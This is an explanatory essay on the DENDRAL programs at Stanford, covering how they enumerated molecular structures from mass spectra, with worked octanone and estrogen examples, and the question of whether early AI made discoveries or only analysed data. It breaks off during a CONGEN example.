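# DENDRAL, early machine discovery, and the difference between analysis and discovery

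## What is being asked when people ask whether a machine made a discovery?

DENDRAL was a family of computer programs that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory data. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientists Edward Feigenbaum and Bruce Buchanan led the work, which began at Stanford University in 1965, and the chemist Carl Djerassi joined them soon afterwards. The group wanted programs that chemists could use, but it also hoped that building a machine to form hypotheses would teach it how scientists form them. That hope started an argument, now about sixty years old, over whether machines can make discoveries or only help the people who do.

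Analysis means interpreting given data when the question and the range of possible answers are already fixed. Discovery means reaching a true and significant result that is new to the field. People disagree about what else a discovery requires, such as whether the discoverer must have chosen the question or understood the answer.

### An unknown compound and an unknown rule

Eight carbon atoms, sixteen hydrogens and one oxygen can form 698 chemically stable molecules without rings. Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum's *Heuristic DENDRAL* describes a run in which their program received that formula and a mass spectrum, a record of the masses and amounts of the charged fragments a molecule breaks into inside an instrument. The program returned three structures, including the correct one, 3-octanone, a chain of eight carbons with the oxygen on the third. The team already knew the answer because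 they had chosen a known compound as a test.

The other case concerns ketoandrostanes, a family of steroids (molecules built around four connected rings). No one had published an account of how this family breaks up in a mass spectrometer. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues reported in *Applications of Artificial Intelligence for Organic Chemistry* (1980) that a later program, Meta-DENDRAL, produced eight rules for the simplest members of the family from spectra of ketoandrostanes whose structures chemists already knew. Each rule gives a set of bonds that tend to break together and the conditions under which they do.

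Heuristic DENDRAL took a single spectrum and returned candidate molecules, while Meta-DENDRAL took many spectra with their molecules and returned generalisations. Their makers saw no sharp break between the two. Buchanan, Feigenbaum and Lederberg, in *Beyond Heuristic DENDRAL*, treated the change as a move towards broader data and more general rules, and Lindsay and colleagues called it a "surprisingly small step". In both cases people chose the question and laid out the range of possible answers, so both programs did analysis. The steroid rules were also new to chemistry, and if they are true and chemists have reason to care about them, they are a discovery too. The same work can be both, which is why asking whether it was analysis or discovery is so often unproductive.

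### Seven molecules with one formula

A chemical formula gives the number of atoms of each kind in a molecule, but not how they connect. Molecules with the same atoms connected or arranged differently are called isomers, and finding how the atoms of an unknown molecule connect is called structure elucidation.

C4H10O is small enough to work through by hand. Carbon forms four bonds, oxygen two and hydrogen one, so the four carbons and the oxygen have 4 × 4 + 2 = 18 bonding sites. Joining those five atoms into one piece takes four bonds, which use eight sites. The ten hydrogens fill the other ten, so the molecule has no rings or double bonds.

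The remaining step is to place the oxygen. If it sits between a carbon and a hydrogen, the molecule is an alcohol. The four carbons form either a straight chain or a chain of three with the fourth as a branch, and each has two places for the oxygen, which makes four alcohols. If the oxygen sits between two carbons, the molecule is an ether. The carbons then divide two and two, or one and three, and the three-carbon piece can attach by its end or its middle, which makes three ethers.

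| Structure | Name | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| CH3–CH2–CH2–CH2–OH | 1-butanol | alcohol |
| CH3–CH2–CH(OH)–CH3 | 2-butanol | alcohol |
| (CH3)2CH–CH2–OH | 2-methyl-1-propanol | alcohol |
| (CH3)3C–OH | 2-methyl-2-propanol | alcohol |
| CH3–CH2–O–CH2–CH3 | diethyl ether | ether |
| CH3–O–CH2–CH2–CH3 | methyl propyl ether | ether |
| CH3–O–CH(CH3)2 | methyl isopropyl ether | ether |

Structures that share a formula are different substances with different properties, and their number climbs fast as molecules grow. Lindsay and colleagues counted 11 ring-free structures for C4H8O, 698 for C8H16O (the octanone case), and 1,936 for C9H18O. The totals were often ten times what professional chemists had guessed. Djerassi explained in the foreword to their book that this matters because a chemist who announces a structure has to be able to claim that no other structure fits the evidence, and nobody can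 claim that without some way of going through the others.

### What a mass spectrometer records

Atoms are too small to see with ordinary optical instruments, so chemists break molecules and weigh the pieces. A sample of less than a milligram goes into the spectrometer and turns to vapour. A beam of electrons hits the molecules, knocking an electron out of some and breaking many apart. An electric field then accelerates the positively charged pieces, and a magnetic field bends their path. Light pieces bend more than heavy ones with the same charge, so pieces of different mass land in different places, where a detector measures how many there are. These measurements form a row of peaks, and the heaviest main peak usually comes from the whole molecule minus one electron.

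The peaks for water are easy to interpret. The peak at 18 matches the whole molecule, 17 the molecule missing one hydrogen, and 16 the oxygen atom alone.

Octanone is harder. One of its tallest peaks is at 57, which is the mass of both C2H5CO, the short end of the molecule with its oxygen, and C4H9, a piece of the long end without oxygen. Another tall peak is at 72, but no single break in 3-octanone leaves a piece of that mass. This peak appears because a hydrogen atom moves to the oxygen as the molecule breaks apart. Impurities and rare heavy forms of the common atoms add more peaks, and sometimes the peak for the whole molecule is missing.

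More precise instruments remove part of the difficulty. Atomic masses are not whole numbers, and the masses of four common pieces that all round to 28 range from 27.9949 (carbon monoxide) to 28.0312 (C2H4). A precise enough measurement shows which atoms a piece contains but not how they connect, since all seven molecules in the table have the same mass. A chemist has to guess a structure, work out how it would break, and check whether the predicted peaks match the measured ones, a process Lindsay and colleagues called a "complex art".

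### Searching for an explanation

Given a structure, a chemist can predict its spectrum from rules about which bonds break. Working backwards from a spectrum is less certain, because several structures may fit it. This kind of inference, from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it, is called abduction. DENDRAL did a version of it by deriving constraints from the data, listing every structure that satisfied them, and ranking the list by predicted spectra. In *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference*, Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum (1969) described the top-ranked structure as the "best explanation". This can only mean the best on the list, since ranking could not recover a correct structure that the list had left out.

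The set of all answers a program can express, and therefore consider, is its hypothesis space. Buchanan and colleagues compared DENDRAL's to the legal moves in chess, where one procedure generates every move the rules allow and the program then looks for good ones among them. With seven candidates, DENDRAL could try each one, but one nitrogen compound with twenty carbons has 14,715,813 candidates in the tables of Lindsay and colleagues. For numbers that large, programs use heuristic search, in which rules of thumb, or heuristics, steer the search towards promising answers without guaranteeing success. A heuristic can throw out the correct answer, and DENDRAL's makers acknowledged that theirs might.

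Many of DENDRAL's heuristics were if-then rules from chemists in Djerassi's laboratory. One was roughly that if there is a tall peak at mass 30 and no other tall peak, the molecule contains a nitrogen atom bonded to two hydrogens and a CH2 group. An expert system is a program that solves problems in a narrow field by applying specialists' knowledge of this sort. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) calls DENDRAL the world's first expert system. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, who built DENDRAL, called that claim debatable in *DENDRAL* (1993) and noted that Allen Newell, a founder of AI, gave the title of "granddaddy" to MYCIN, a later Stanford program for treating infections.

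The question also concerns the representation, meaning the concepts and notation in which a program's data and hypotheses are written. DENDRAL stored a molecule as a graph, a set of points joined by lines, with no lengths or angles. This suited mass spectrometry, which reveals little about shape, but it left out some differences between molecules. For example, 2-butanol exists in two forms that are mirror images of each other. Chemists count them as different molecules, which makes eight C4H10O isomers, but early versions of DENDRAL had one graph for both and so would have counted seven. A search cannot return an answer that its notation cannot express. People chose this notation, and Buchanan and colleagues remarked that no program of the time could make such a choice successfully.

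### Five questions

People who disagree about whether a machine made a discovery often agree about what happened. They differ over which part of it the machine has to have done. Five questions bring the parts out, and they apply as well to the AI systems of 2026 as to DENDRAL:

1. Who posed the problem?
2. Who supplied the concepts and the range of possible answers?
3. Was the result new to the field?
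4. Who tested it?
5. Who explained why it holds?

Analysis and discovery can come apart at every one of these.

Lederberg was involved in NASA's plans to search for life on Mars, and according to Lindsay and colleagues he wanted a way to identify compounds there that no library on Earth had catalogued. If DENDRAL had flown to Mars and identified one, a person would have posed the problem and an algorithm would have fixed the possible answers. The work would therefore have been entirely analysis, but the result would still have been a very important discovery. DENDRAL never flew, because engineers froze the design of the Viking landers before any computer fit for space could run it.

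Sceptics' best argument is that these programs did not supply their own concepts. Lindsay and colleagues divided discovery into two problems: choosing a language in which to state hypotheses, and choosing a sentence in that language that explains the data. DENDRAL attempted only the second. Meta-DENDRAL had the same limit; its makers wrote that it "does not invent new primitives". If a discoverer must supply the concepts, neither program qualifies. But most working scientists inherit the concepts of their field and look for true statements that use them, so this standard would also exclude most published research. However, scientists can look for new concepts when the old ones fail, and these programs could not. King, whose career went into building robot scientists, still describes the invention of concepts that the designers never specified as an unresolved challenge.

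Novelty depends on the state of the literature and hardly at all on the program. Before trying the ketoandrostanes, the DENDRAL group ran Meta-DENDRAL on a set of simple nitrogen compounds. It produced five rules, all of which chemists already knew. This was rediscovery, though the same method later produced the unpublished steroid rules. Routine analysis can also give a new result. DENDRAL programs helped chemists infer the structures of sterols, a kind of steroid, extracted from marine organisms, and a newly extracted compound can have a structure that no one has seen before. Whether a new result matters is a separate question, since it can be trivial.

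DENDRAL checked each candidate against data that chemists had already collected, and ran no experiments itself. King distinguishes two kinds of machine that do run experiments. A self-driving laboratory chooses, runs and analyses experiments within a domain that people have defined, often to find the best recipe or compound. What King calls an AI Scientist also forms hypotheses and revises them in light of the results. A self-driving laboratory can test thousands of samples unaided without going beyond its original question, while human theorists still get credit for discoveries that other people test. So doing one's own testing seems neither necessary nor sufficient for discovery, though it makes a claim easier to believe.

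Meta-DENDRAL's rules describe which bonds break but not why, and DENDRAL contained none of the quantum mechanics that might explain it. The chemists could not always explain why either. In a condensed dialogue printed by Buchanan and colleagues, a programmer asks the chemist teaching the program about ketones, the class that includes octanone, to go step by step through the hydrogen shift that produces the peak at 72. The chemist admits that no one can really give the sequence of events. Chemists know that an ion of mass 100 turns into one of mass 72, and they rely on it. Lindsay and colleagues distinguished hypotheses that describe a regularity from those that explain it, and wrote that young sciences consist largely of the descriptive sort. Anyone who wants to make explanation a condition of discovery has to decide whether those descriptive hypotheses count as discoveries.

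### From 1965 to 2026

The main work, listed mostly by date of publication, begins with DENDRAL in 1965. *A Heuristic Programming Study of Theory Formation in Science* (Buchanan, Feigenbaum and Lederberg, 1971) described Meta-DENDRAL. The list continues with MYCIN (1976), AM (1977), MOLGEN (by 1980), EURISKO (1983), Don Swanson's literature-based discovery (1986), BACON (1987), Jan Żytkow's computer-controlled laboratory (1990), Adam (2004 and 2009), Eve (2015), AlphaFold 2 (2021), Coscientist (2023), ChemCrow, The AI Scientist and AlphaFold 3 (all 2024), the similarly named Co-Scientist (2026), and the disputed enzyme system of September 2026.

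## How did DENDRAL work out the structure of a molecule?

### How the project began

In 1960 NASA asked Lederberg to set up an instrument laboratory at Stanford, where staff began designing ways to test for life on Mars. They came to favour the mass spectrometer. In *How DENDRAL was conceived and born*, Lederberg explains that the instrument is very sensitive and that its users need not guess in advance which molecules they will find. In a longer version of this memoir, Lederberg (1990) traces his interest in space to November 1957, when the biologist J.B.S. Haldane teased him in Calcutta that they might see a Soviet thermonuclear explosion on the moon during that night's eclipse. Lederberg decided that someone had to speak up for science in the space programme.

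The instrument raised a problem of arithmetic. It measures mass, and many collections of atoms have the same mass. If hydrogen counts as 1, carbon as 12, nitrogen as 14 and oxygen as 16, then every formula of mass m is a whole-number solution of

h + 12c + 14n + 16o = m.

Finding every formula with a given mass is like finding every way to make up a sum from coins of four values. Hundreds of formulas have a mass of 718. Lederberg found that he could greatly shorten the search by first applying the rules on how many bonds each atom forms, before having a computer try the combinations. He then spent 1963 and 1964 working out how to represent molecules as graphs, which show how the atoms connect.

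Feigenbaum had studied under Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, and wanted to build a program that reasoned from data to hypotheses as scientists do, and to try it on a real science. He met Lederberg on 6 April 1963 at a meeting on computer models of thought. When he joined the Stanford faculty in January 1965, he asked Lederberg for a suitable problem, and Lederberg suggested mass spectra. Georgia Sutherland turned Lederberg's scheme into a working LISP program and issued her first report on it in February 1967. Buchanan joined the project and brought a philosopher's interest in method. Djerassi, who was an expert in mass spectrometry but knew nothing about computers, supplied the chemistry with the help of his laboratory.

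Sources date the start of the project to 1964 or 1965, depending on which event they treat as the beginning. Lindsay and colleagues start from 1964, when Lederberg devised his procedure for listing molecules, and place the turn to AI in 1965. The project's twenty-fifth anniversary symposium was held in December 1990, which puts the start at the collaboration with Feigenbaum.

The founders also argued over whether the program's work deserved to be called "theory formation". Feigenbaum remembered going "round and round" on the question. They chose "hypothesis formation" and kept "theory formation" for the later Meta-DENDRAL.

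### Listing every structure once

A molecule without rings, drawn without its hydrogens, is a tree, meaning that exactly one path joins any two atoms. There are many ways to write the same tree, depending on where the writer starts. For example, Buchanan and colleagues give ten correct ways to write one molecule as a line of symbols. In that molecule, a carbon atom has single bonds to an NH2 group and an OCH3 group, and a double bond to a sulfur atom. A program with no fixed starting point would keep producing the same molecule in different forms, and would have to compare each new structure with all the earlier ones.

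Lederberg solved this by starting from the middle of the molecule. In 1869 the mathematician Jordan had proved that every tree has exactly one centre, which is either an atom whose branches each hold fewer than half of the tree's atoms or a bond with exactly half the atoms on each side. The molecule above has five atoms other than hydrogen. The branches of its middle carbon hold one, one and two of them, each fewer than half of the five, so that carbon is the centre.

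Further rules fix the order of the branches, with small ones before large ones. They leave a single standard, or canonical, form, `C.:.NSO.C`, in which a dot means a single bond and a colon a double bond. The middle carbon is written first, followed by its three bonds and then the atoms they lead to, in the same order. It has a single bond to nitrogen, a double bond to sulfur and a single bond to an oxygen, which is bonded to another carbon. Lederberg named the procedure the dendritic algorithm, from the Greek for tree, and shortened this to DENDRAL.

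The same rules can list molecules as well as name them. The program chooses a type of centre, divides the remaining atoms among the branches in every permitted way, and builds each branch by the same method. For example, the six carbons in C6H14 can form only five molecules.

| Centre | Carbons in each branch | Molecule |
|---|---|---|
| a bond | 3 and 3, both straight | hexane |
| a bond | 3 and 3, one straight and one forked | 2-methylpentane |
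| a bond | 3 and 3, both forked | 2,3-dimethylbutane |
| an atom with three branches | 1, 2 and 2 | 3-methylpentane |
| an atom with four branches | 1, 1, 1 and 2 | 2,2-dimethylbutane |

An atom with two branches cannot be the centre here, because one branch would hold at least three of the other five carbons, and three is half the carbons in the molecule.

The list is complete because every tree has a centre, and the program tries every centre and every way of dividing the atoms around it. It has no repeats because no tree has two centres and the program writes the branches in only one order, so "one straight and one forked" is not listed again as "one forked and one straight". The guarantee covers every structure that respects the number of bonds each atom can form, and depends on no other chemistry.

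To exclude structures too unstable to exist, chemists then gave the program a list of forbidden patterns, such as two oxygens joined to each other, and it checked for them each time it added an atom. The bonding rules alone allow 790 ring-free structures for C8H16O, the formula of octanone. Excluding the 92 that have an OH group directly on a double-bonded carbon, another forbidden pattern, leaves 698.

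Lederberg's procedure could not handle rings. In 1974 Harold Brown, Larry Hjelmeland and Larry Masinter published an extension that could, with a proof that it was correct. It first sets aside some of the atoms to form rings and builds the possible ring systems from a catalogue of several thousand basic patterns. It then treats each ring system as one large atom in a tree. The proof covers the algorithm but not the code, so the group also checked the program's totals against independent calculations. This version became the core of CONGEN, the program that chemists outside the project later used.

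### From 698 structures to three

Lederberg pointed out that if a sample had no nitrogen, it would be foolish to generate every structure containing nitrogen and then strike them out one by one. Working out such constraints first takes much less work, and this is the planning stage of plan-generate-test.

The 1968 planner tested for eighteen chemical groups, using a set of conditions on the spectrum for each. Groups that passed went onto a list called GOODLIST, and groups that failed went onto BADLIST. The generator built only structures that contained everything on GOODLIST and nothing on BADLIST. It treated each required group as a single large atom, so it also had fewer pieces to arrange.

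The program needed the molecule's formula, which chemists usually obtained from a high-resolution measurement, but in roughly a fifth of spectra the peak for the whole molecule is missing. MOLION, a later part of the planner, estimated the molecule's mass from the other peaks. It relied on the assumption that a piece that breaks off the whole molecule will also break off some fragment of it, so the gap between two recorded peaks may equal the gap between the heaviest recorded peak and the missing one. Lindsay and colleagues give the example of an ester whose heaviest recorded peak was at 189. Two of its lower peaks, 143 and 88, are 55 apart, and 189 + 55 = 244, which is the right mass and ranked first among eighteen surviving guesses. Across 265 compounds, the right mass was among the top three guesses 89% of the time and the top five 97% of the time.

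Octanone has a mass of 128. It is a ketone, meaning that it has a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen (C=O) between two other carbons. A ketone tends to break on either side of the C=O. Both breaks can leave the C=O on the charged piece, so the masses of the two pieces add up to the mass of the whole molecule plus one extra C=O, which weighs 28. Each piece can then lose its C=O and appear again 28 lower. The 1969 paper accordingly gives these conditions for a ketone of mass M:

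- there are two peaks, x1 and x2, with x1 + x2 = M + 28;
- the peaks at x1 − 28 and x2 − 28 are both high;
- at least one of x1 and x2 is high.

"High" means at least 11% of the tallest peak. In 3-octanone the two pieces weigh 57 and 99, which add up to the required 156. Their lighter versions weigh 29 and 71.

The published spectrum starts at mass 41, so it has no record of the peak at 29, and on a strict reading the pair 57 and 99 fails the test. But 71 and 85 also add up to 156, and the peaks 28 below them, at 43 and 57, are both high. The spectrum therefore passes the test, but through a pair that would put the C=O in the wrong place. The general rule thus showed that the molecule was a ketone, but not which one.

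By hand count, the formula allows 33 ketones. Seventeen have a one-carbon group on one side of the C=O and a six-carbon group on the other, eight have two carbons and five, and eight have three and four. (Buchanan and colleagues write "forty", which seems to be a slip or a rough figure.) The planner chose among these with narrower tests. For a two-carbon (ethyl) group, it required high peaks at 57, 72, M − 29 and M − 57, the last two of which are 99 and 71 here. The heights at 57, 72, 99 and 71 were 80, 44, 31 and 36, so this test passed. The test for a one-carbon group required a high peak at 58, and the tests for three-carbon groups required one at 86. Both peaks had a height of 2, so those tests failed.

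This leaves the eight ketones with an ethyl group and a five-carbon group, and the peak at 72 narrows them further. The peak comes from the McLafferty rearrangement, in which a hydrogen on the third carbon from the C=O moves to the oxygen and the bond between the first and second carbons breaks. The remaining fragment consists of the ethyl group, the C=O with its new hydrogen, and the first carbon with anything attached to it. The fragment weighs 72 if that carbon has only hydrogens attached, and more otherwise. Applying this rule by hand to the eight candidates gives the following masses.

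| Candidate | Mass after the rearrangement | On the program's list? |
|---|---|---|
| 3-octanone | 72 | yes |
| 5-methyl-3-heptanone | 72 | yes |
| 6-methyl-3-heptanone | 72 | yes |
| 5,5-dimethyl-3-hexanone | 72 | no |
| 4-methyl-3-heptanone | 86 | no |
| 4,5-dimethyl-3-hexanone | 86 | no |
| 4-ethyl-3-hexanone | 100 | no |
| 4,4-dimethyl-3-hexanone | 100 | no |

The program returned the first three but missed the fourth, 5,5-dimethyl-3-hexanone, which should also give a peak at 72. The planner's stored pattern for ethyl ketones seems to have included a hydrogen on the second carbon past the carbonyl group, and in this molecule that carbon has none. The omission did no harm here, but if the sample had been 5,5-dimethyl-3-hexanone, the program could not have found it.

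### Predicting and ranking

The testing stage worked in the opposite direction. For each candidate a program called the Predictor calculated the spectrum that the molecule ought to give, by going through its bonds one at a time and estimating how often each would break and which piece would keep the charge. For an ordinary bond between two carbons, the height of the peak for one piece was

I = (Z1 + Z2 + Z3 + W1) × W2 × W3 × W4.

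Z1 rises with the number of branches next to the bond, and Z2 with the number of atoms there other than carbon and hydrogen. Z3 is twice the length of the carbon chain in the other piece, because long chains break off easily. W1 counts the atoms in the piece other than carbon and hydrogen. W2 and W3 multiply the result by up to five if the broken end has certain atoms attached, such as nitrogen or oxygen, and W4 allows for a nearby double bond. Special rules for ketones, alcohols, ethers and amines overrode most of this.

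Buchanan and colleagues acknowledged that some of the numbers had support in the literature, but many were chosen for simplicity, in "deference to the intuitions of professionals, or out of ignorance".

A final routine compared the predictions with the measured spectrum. The Predictor marked some peaks as theoretically significant, and the routine rejected any candidate with a significant peak missing from the recorded range. It ranked the rest by how many significant peaks they explained, without penalising them for leaving measured peaks unexplained. The group had first tried purely numerical scores and found them inadequate, because some peaks matter far more to a chemist than others of the same height.

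DENDRAL ranked the candidates incorrectly in the octanone run. The Predictor gave 5-methyl-3-heptanone a peak at 72 but not 3-octanone or 6-methyl-3-heptanone, though by the chemists' rule all three should have one. As a result, 5-methyl-3-heptanone scored five and came first, while the correct molecule scored four and tied for second. None of the three predictions included the tallest peak in the real spectrum, at 43.

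The planner accepted an ethyl ketone only if the spectrum had a peak at 72, but the Predictor then failed to produce that peak for two of the three ketones the planner had accepted. Both programs contained a theory of mass spectrometry, but in different forms used by different routines. Buchanan and colleagues described this duplication as a difficulty in 1969 and could only hope that the two versions were compatible. They kept modifying the program as chemists found errors of this sort, and the special rules for ketones had come from earlier corrections of the same kind.

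### How far the evidence cut the list

The companion run, on 4-octanone, went better. The planner left two structures. The testing stage rejected 2-methyl-4-heptanone because it should have given a peak at 100, which was absent, and this left only the correct structure.

Amines, which contain nitrogen, show how the method handled larger numbers of possible structures. For these compounds, the group wrote a program to produce the planning rules. It listed 31 arrangements of the atoms next to the nitrogen and, for each one, worked out the seven combinations of neighbouring bonds that could break. One test compound was N,N-dimethyl-1-octadecylamine, a nitrogen with two one-carbon groups and a straight chain of eighteen carbons. Its formula, C20H43N, has 14,715,813 possible structures. Lindsay and colleagues report that the mass spectrum reduced these to 1,284,792.

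That is exactly four times 321,198, the number of ways to arrange a group of seventeen carbons. This suggests that the spectrum had narrowed the surroundings of the nitrogen to four possibilities and given no information about the other seventeen carbons. This makes sense chemically, because amines break mostly next to the nitrogen.

The group then added data from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which measures the frequencies a sample's atomic nuclei absorb in a strong magnetic field. NMR can show how many methyl groups (CH3) a molecule has. Every branch of a carbon chain ends in a methyl group, so the count limits the possible branching. With this limit, only one structure was left.

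| Sample | Structures with its formula | Left after planning | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-octanone | 698 | 3 | 3, with the right one tied for second |
| 4-octanone | 698 | 2 | 1, the right one |
| N,N-dimethyl-1-octadecylamine | 14,715,813 | 1,284,792 | 1 after adding NMR data, the right one |

The amine result depended on the choice of sample. A straight chain has the fewest methyl groups possible, so counting its methyl groups rules out the most candidates. A molecule with several branches would have left many more candidates. Still, the result shows that two weak sources of evidence can be very strong together if a program can apply both to the same list. Lindsay and colleagues compared this to a jigsaw puzzle, which would be very hard to solve with only the shapes of the pieces or only the picture.

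The group also compared DENDRAL with chemists. Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum (1969), in *Understanding Information Processes of Scientific Inference*, report that in July 1969 Djerassi set his graduate seminar three spectra. He gave the students only what the program got, which was the formulas and the fact that the molecules had no rings. On the first problem, the program and one graduate student found the structure, while another student and a postdoctoral fellow came close. On the second, the program was right, two students gave sets of two and four structures that included the answer, and the postdoctoral fellow missed it. On the third, the program missed the answer and the fellow narrowed it to two structures. The program took two to five minutes on each problem, and the chemists took fifteen to forty.

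Mass spectrometrists who saw this said that the program did as well as graduate students and postdoctoral fellows within its narrow field, though the group admitted that these judges were sympathetic. Three problems are too few to prove them right, but they do show that the program solved problems that trained chemists found difficult.

### Getting the rules out of chemists

No textbook contained the rules DENDRAL needed. In 1969, Buchanan and colleagues compared the theory of mass spectrometry to the theory of good chess, a set of principles and generalisations with scattered exceptions. So a programmer sat at a terminal with a chemist for an hour or two at a time, wrote down what the chemist said, turned it into code, and came back with the results.

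For ketones, the chemist began with three processes: the break next to the C=O, the loss of the C=O from the resulting pieces, and the McLafferty rearrangement. At the second session he saw that the program had predicted a rearrangement that should not have been there, and he remembered two more facts while rereading the literature. The first was that the two breaks beside the C=O produce peaks of different heights, with the stronger peak coming from the loss of the larger carbon group. The programmer added this rule, but within a few months bad predictions led the team to change it, since peak height depended on more than size. The second was that a peak one unit heavier often accompanies the rearrangement peak. The chemist could not explain where the extra mass came from. The programmer suggested adding such a peak after every rearrangement, partly because the existing code made this easy,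 so the structure of the program also influenced the theory.

At first each change to the chemistry meant rewriting parts of the program. Buchanan then moved the chemistry into tables of explicit rules, separate from the routines that applied them, and a chemist could revise a rule several times in one session. The planner had a routine that prompted a chemist at the terminal for the peaks and structure of a new group. Lederberg considered separating the rules from the routines a turning point, and the practice later became standard in expert systems. But the chemists still had to work out what their rules were, and this remained the bottleneck. Lederberg called the process "unbelievably arduous" and said that 90% of the effort went into debugging and checking.

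### Knowledge and general methods

Around 1965 many AI researchers wanted methods that would work on any problem. Allen Newell, Simon and others had built the General Problem Solver to solve many kinds of problem with one procedure, and others hoped that a single technique for proving theorems in logic could answer all sorts of questions. DENDRAL's makers instead gave their program knowledge of one narrow subject. Lederberg worried that they had merely built a special case. He recalled, without a document to confirm it, that Feigenbaum said this was the point. The program's power came from knowledge rather than clever tricks, and Feigenbaum thought that was itself a general lesson. The group set out the idea in 1971, and Lederberg summed it up as "knowledge IS power".

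The octanone run supports Feigenbaum's view. The generator's logic doesn't favour one structure over another, and a few facts about how ketones break apart accounted for nearly all the eliminations. Lindsay and colleagues added that human expertise also seems to depend on knowledge of a particular field, since champion chess players are not usually expert chemists.

There are reasons to be careful about how widely the lesson applies. The generator is itself a general mathematical method, and without it the chemists' rules would have had no complete list of structures to narrow down. Chemistry also suits the approach unusually well. Lederberg noted that it has a mathematical structure of its own, so a program can list every legal answer and recognise a solution when its predicted spectrum matches the data, and few subjects allow both. Lindsay and colleagues conceded that DENDRAL's success,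 set against the failures of general systems, "does not, of course, decide the issue". They thought general principles might still exist in methods for acquiring specialised knowledge, which was the reason for building Meta-DENDRAL.

### What people supplied and what the program added

People chose the problem and the samples. They supplied the formula, the idea of a molecule as a graph, the proof that every tree has one centre, the forbidden patterns, the tests for chemical groups, the numbers in the Predictor and the scoring method. When the program failed, people found out why and repaired it.

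The program added thoroughness, because it could go through hundreds of thousands of structures without skipping or repeating any, and it applied every rule to every candidate. This gave a chemist grounds to claim that no other structure fitted, but the claim was only as good as the rules that had shaped the list, as the missing hexanone shows.

DENDRAL's lists could also include molecules that chemists had not yet made. Buchanan and colleagues used the generator to search the chemical literature for the isomers of threonine, an amino acid with the formula C4H9NO3. About 750 of them were chemically stable under the program's rules, but only about sixty appeared in standard reference works.

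## What did chemists get from DENDRAL?

By 1971 DENDRAL could work on ketones, ethers, alcohols, amines and two families of sulfur compounds. These were small molecules without rings, each with a single reactive group. The steroids that interested Djerassi's laboratory have four rings, so the program could not list their structures or interpret their spectra. The team built an automatic program for one family of steroids and then a general tool, CONGEN, in which the chemist did much of the work that DENDRAL had done automatically.

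### Why rings were hard

Extending Lederberg's tree procedure to rings was hard mainly because of symmetry. For example, there are 15 ways to attach OH groups to two of the six identical carbons in a benzene ring, but they give only three molecules, because all that matters is whether the groups are on neighbouring carbons, separated by one carbon, or opposite each other. A program that listed all 15 would repeat the same three molecules. Lindsay and colleagues recalled in 1993 that ruling out such duplicates was extremely difficult.

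Rings also changed the spectra, because breaking one bond splits a chain in two but only opens a ring. A piece comes off a ring when two bonds break, or three if the break runs through two rings that share a side. The rules chemists had supplied for ketones did not cover these breaks, and different families of ring compounds break in different places.

### The estrogen planner

The team began with estrogens, a family of steroid hormones, before it had the ring generator of 1974. Djerassi's laboratory had their precise spectra. The chemist had to give the planner for this family the skeleton that all the molecules share, a list of the ways that skeleton tends to break, and a spectrum. The planner then worked out which extra atoms were attached to the skeleton, and where.

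One test compound was 16α-hydroxyestrone. Given its formula, the planner had to place three oxygens and one double bond on the skeleton. Carbons 15, 16 and 17 of the skeleton are in the last ring. Three of the five breaks on the list cut that ring in different places, so each leaves a charged piece with a different number of these carbons.

| Break | Carbons of the three that stay on the charged piece | What the peaks suggest is attached to that piece (total peak height, %) |
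|---|---|---|
| B | none | one oxygen (133) |
| C | 15 | one oxygen (60) |
| D | 15 and 16 | two oxygens (16), or one oxygen (15), or one oxygen and the double bond (5) |

The charged piece from break B has only one oxygen, so the other two oxygens and the double bond must be on carbons 15, 16 and 17. The piece from break C also includes carbon 15 but still has one oxygen, so nothing is attached to 15. Break D adds carbon 16, and its peaks can be read in three ways. If the piece has two oxygens, the second is on 16 and the third is on 17 with the double bond. If it has one, the other two are on 17. In the last reading, the double bond is on 16 and the other two oxygens are on 17.

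The peak heights for the first two readings were nearly equal, at 16 and 15, so the planner sent all three placements to the testing stage, which rejected two and kept the right one. The planner narrowed the position of the remaining oxygen only to carbons 1 to 10. Chemists could place it at carbon 3, where estrogens normally have an oxygen.

In their 1980 book Lindsay and colleagues list the results for 45 reference samples. Counting down their list gives the following totals.

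| Planner's result | Samples |
|---|---|
| one structure, the right one | 27 |
| two to five structures, including the right one | 9 |
| only wrong structures | 6 |
| no result that could be scored | 3 |

In five of the six failures, the planner returned a single wrong structure, and nothing in its output would have warned a chemist working on a real unknown. One of the unscored samples was labeled an acetyl derivative of estradiol, but the planner's result pointed to an extra ring or double bond. The chemists accepted that the label was wrong but had not yet identified the sample.

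Mixtures were a harder test. Chemists usually separate a mixture before analysing it, but the planner worked from spectra of whole mixtures, some containing as little as 14 millionths of a gram. The 1980 book compares the planner's results for eight mixtures with published analyses done by conventional methods. For one mixture, the conventional analysis had reported estrone and 2-methoxyestrone. The planner reported both, along with three more molecular masses that the published analysis did not mention. The comparison doesn't show whether anyone later confirmed the extra three. The conventional analysts did better on shape, since they could tell estradiol-17α from estradiol-17β, which differ only in which side of the ring an OH group is on. The planner represented only the connections between atoms, so it could not express the difference.

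The planner did well against specialists at keeping track of many overlapping pieces of evidence, which is a narrower achievement than being a better chemist. The critical essay *Dendral and Meta-Dendral: The Myth and the Reality* points out that chemists normally know where a sample came from and how someone isolated it, but the project's contests withheld this information from the graduate students who competed. The essay also notes that the planner's method works only if the attached atoms don't change how the skeleton usually breaks, which is true of simple estrogens but not of many other compounds. Preparing the planner for a new family as complex as the estrogens could take one or two months.

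### CONGEN

CONGEN is short for "constrained generation". The chemist types in a formula and states what the molecule must and must not contain, such as particular groups of atoms, rings of a certain size, or a number of hydrogens on a given piece. The program then lists every structure that fits. The constraints can come from any kind of evidence, so a chemist can combine a mass spectrum with NMR, infrared measurements, chemical reactions and knowledge of the sample's source.

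Lindsay and colleagues reproduce a session for a compound with the formula C12H14O. Twelve carbons with only single bonds and no rings would hold 26 hydrogens. This molecule has 12 fewer, and each ring or double bond accounts for two of the missing hydrogens, so it has six rings and double bonds in total. The chemist knows that exactly three are double bonds, one C=O and two C=C, which leaves three rings. The chemist also knows that the C=O is part of a five-membered ring and has three hydrogens on the carbons next to it, and that the molecule has no CH3 groups and no rings of three or four atoms.

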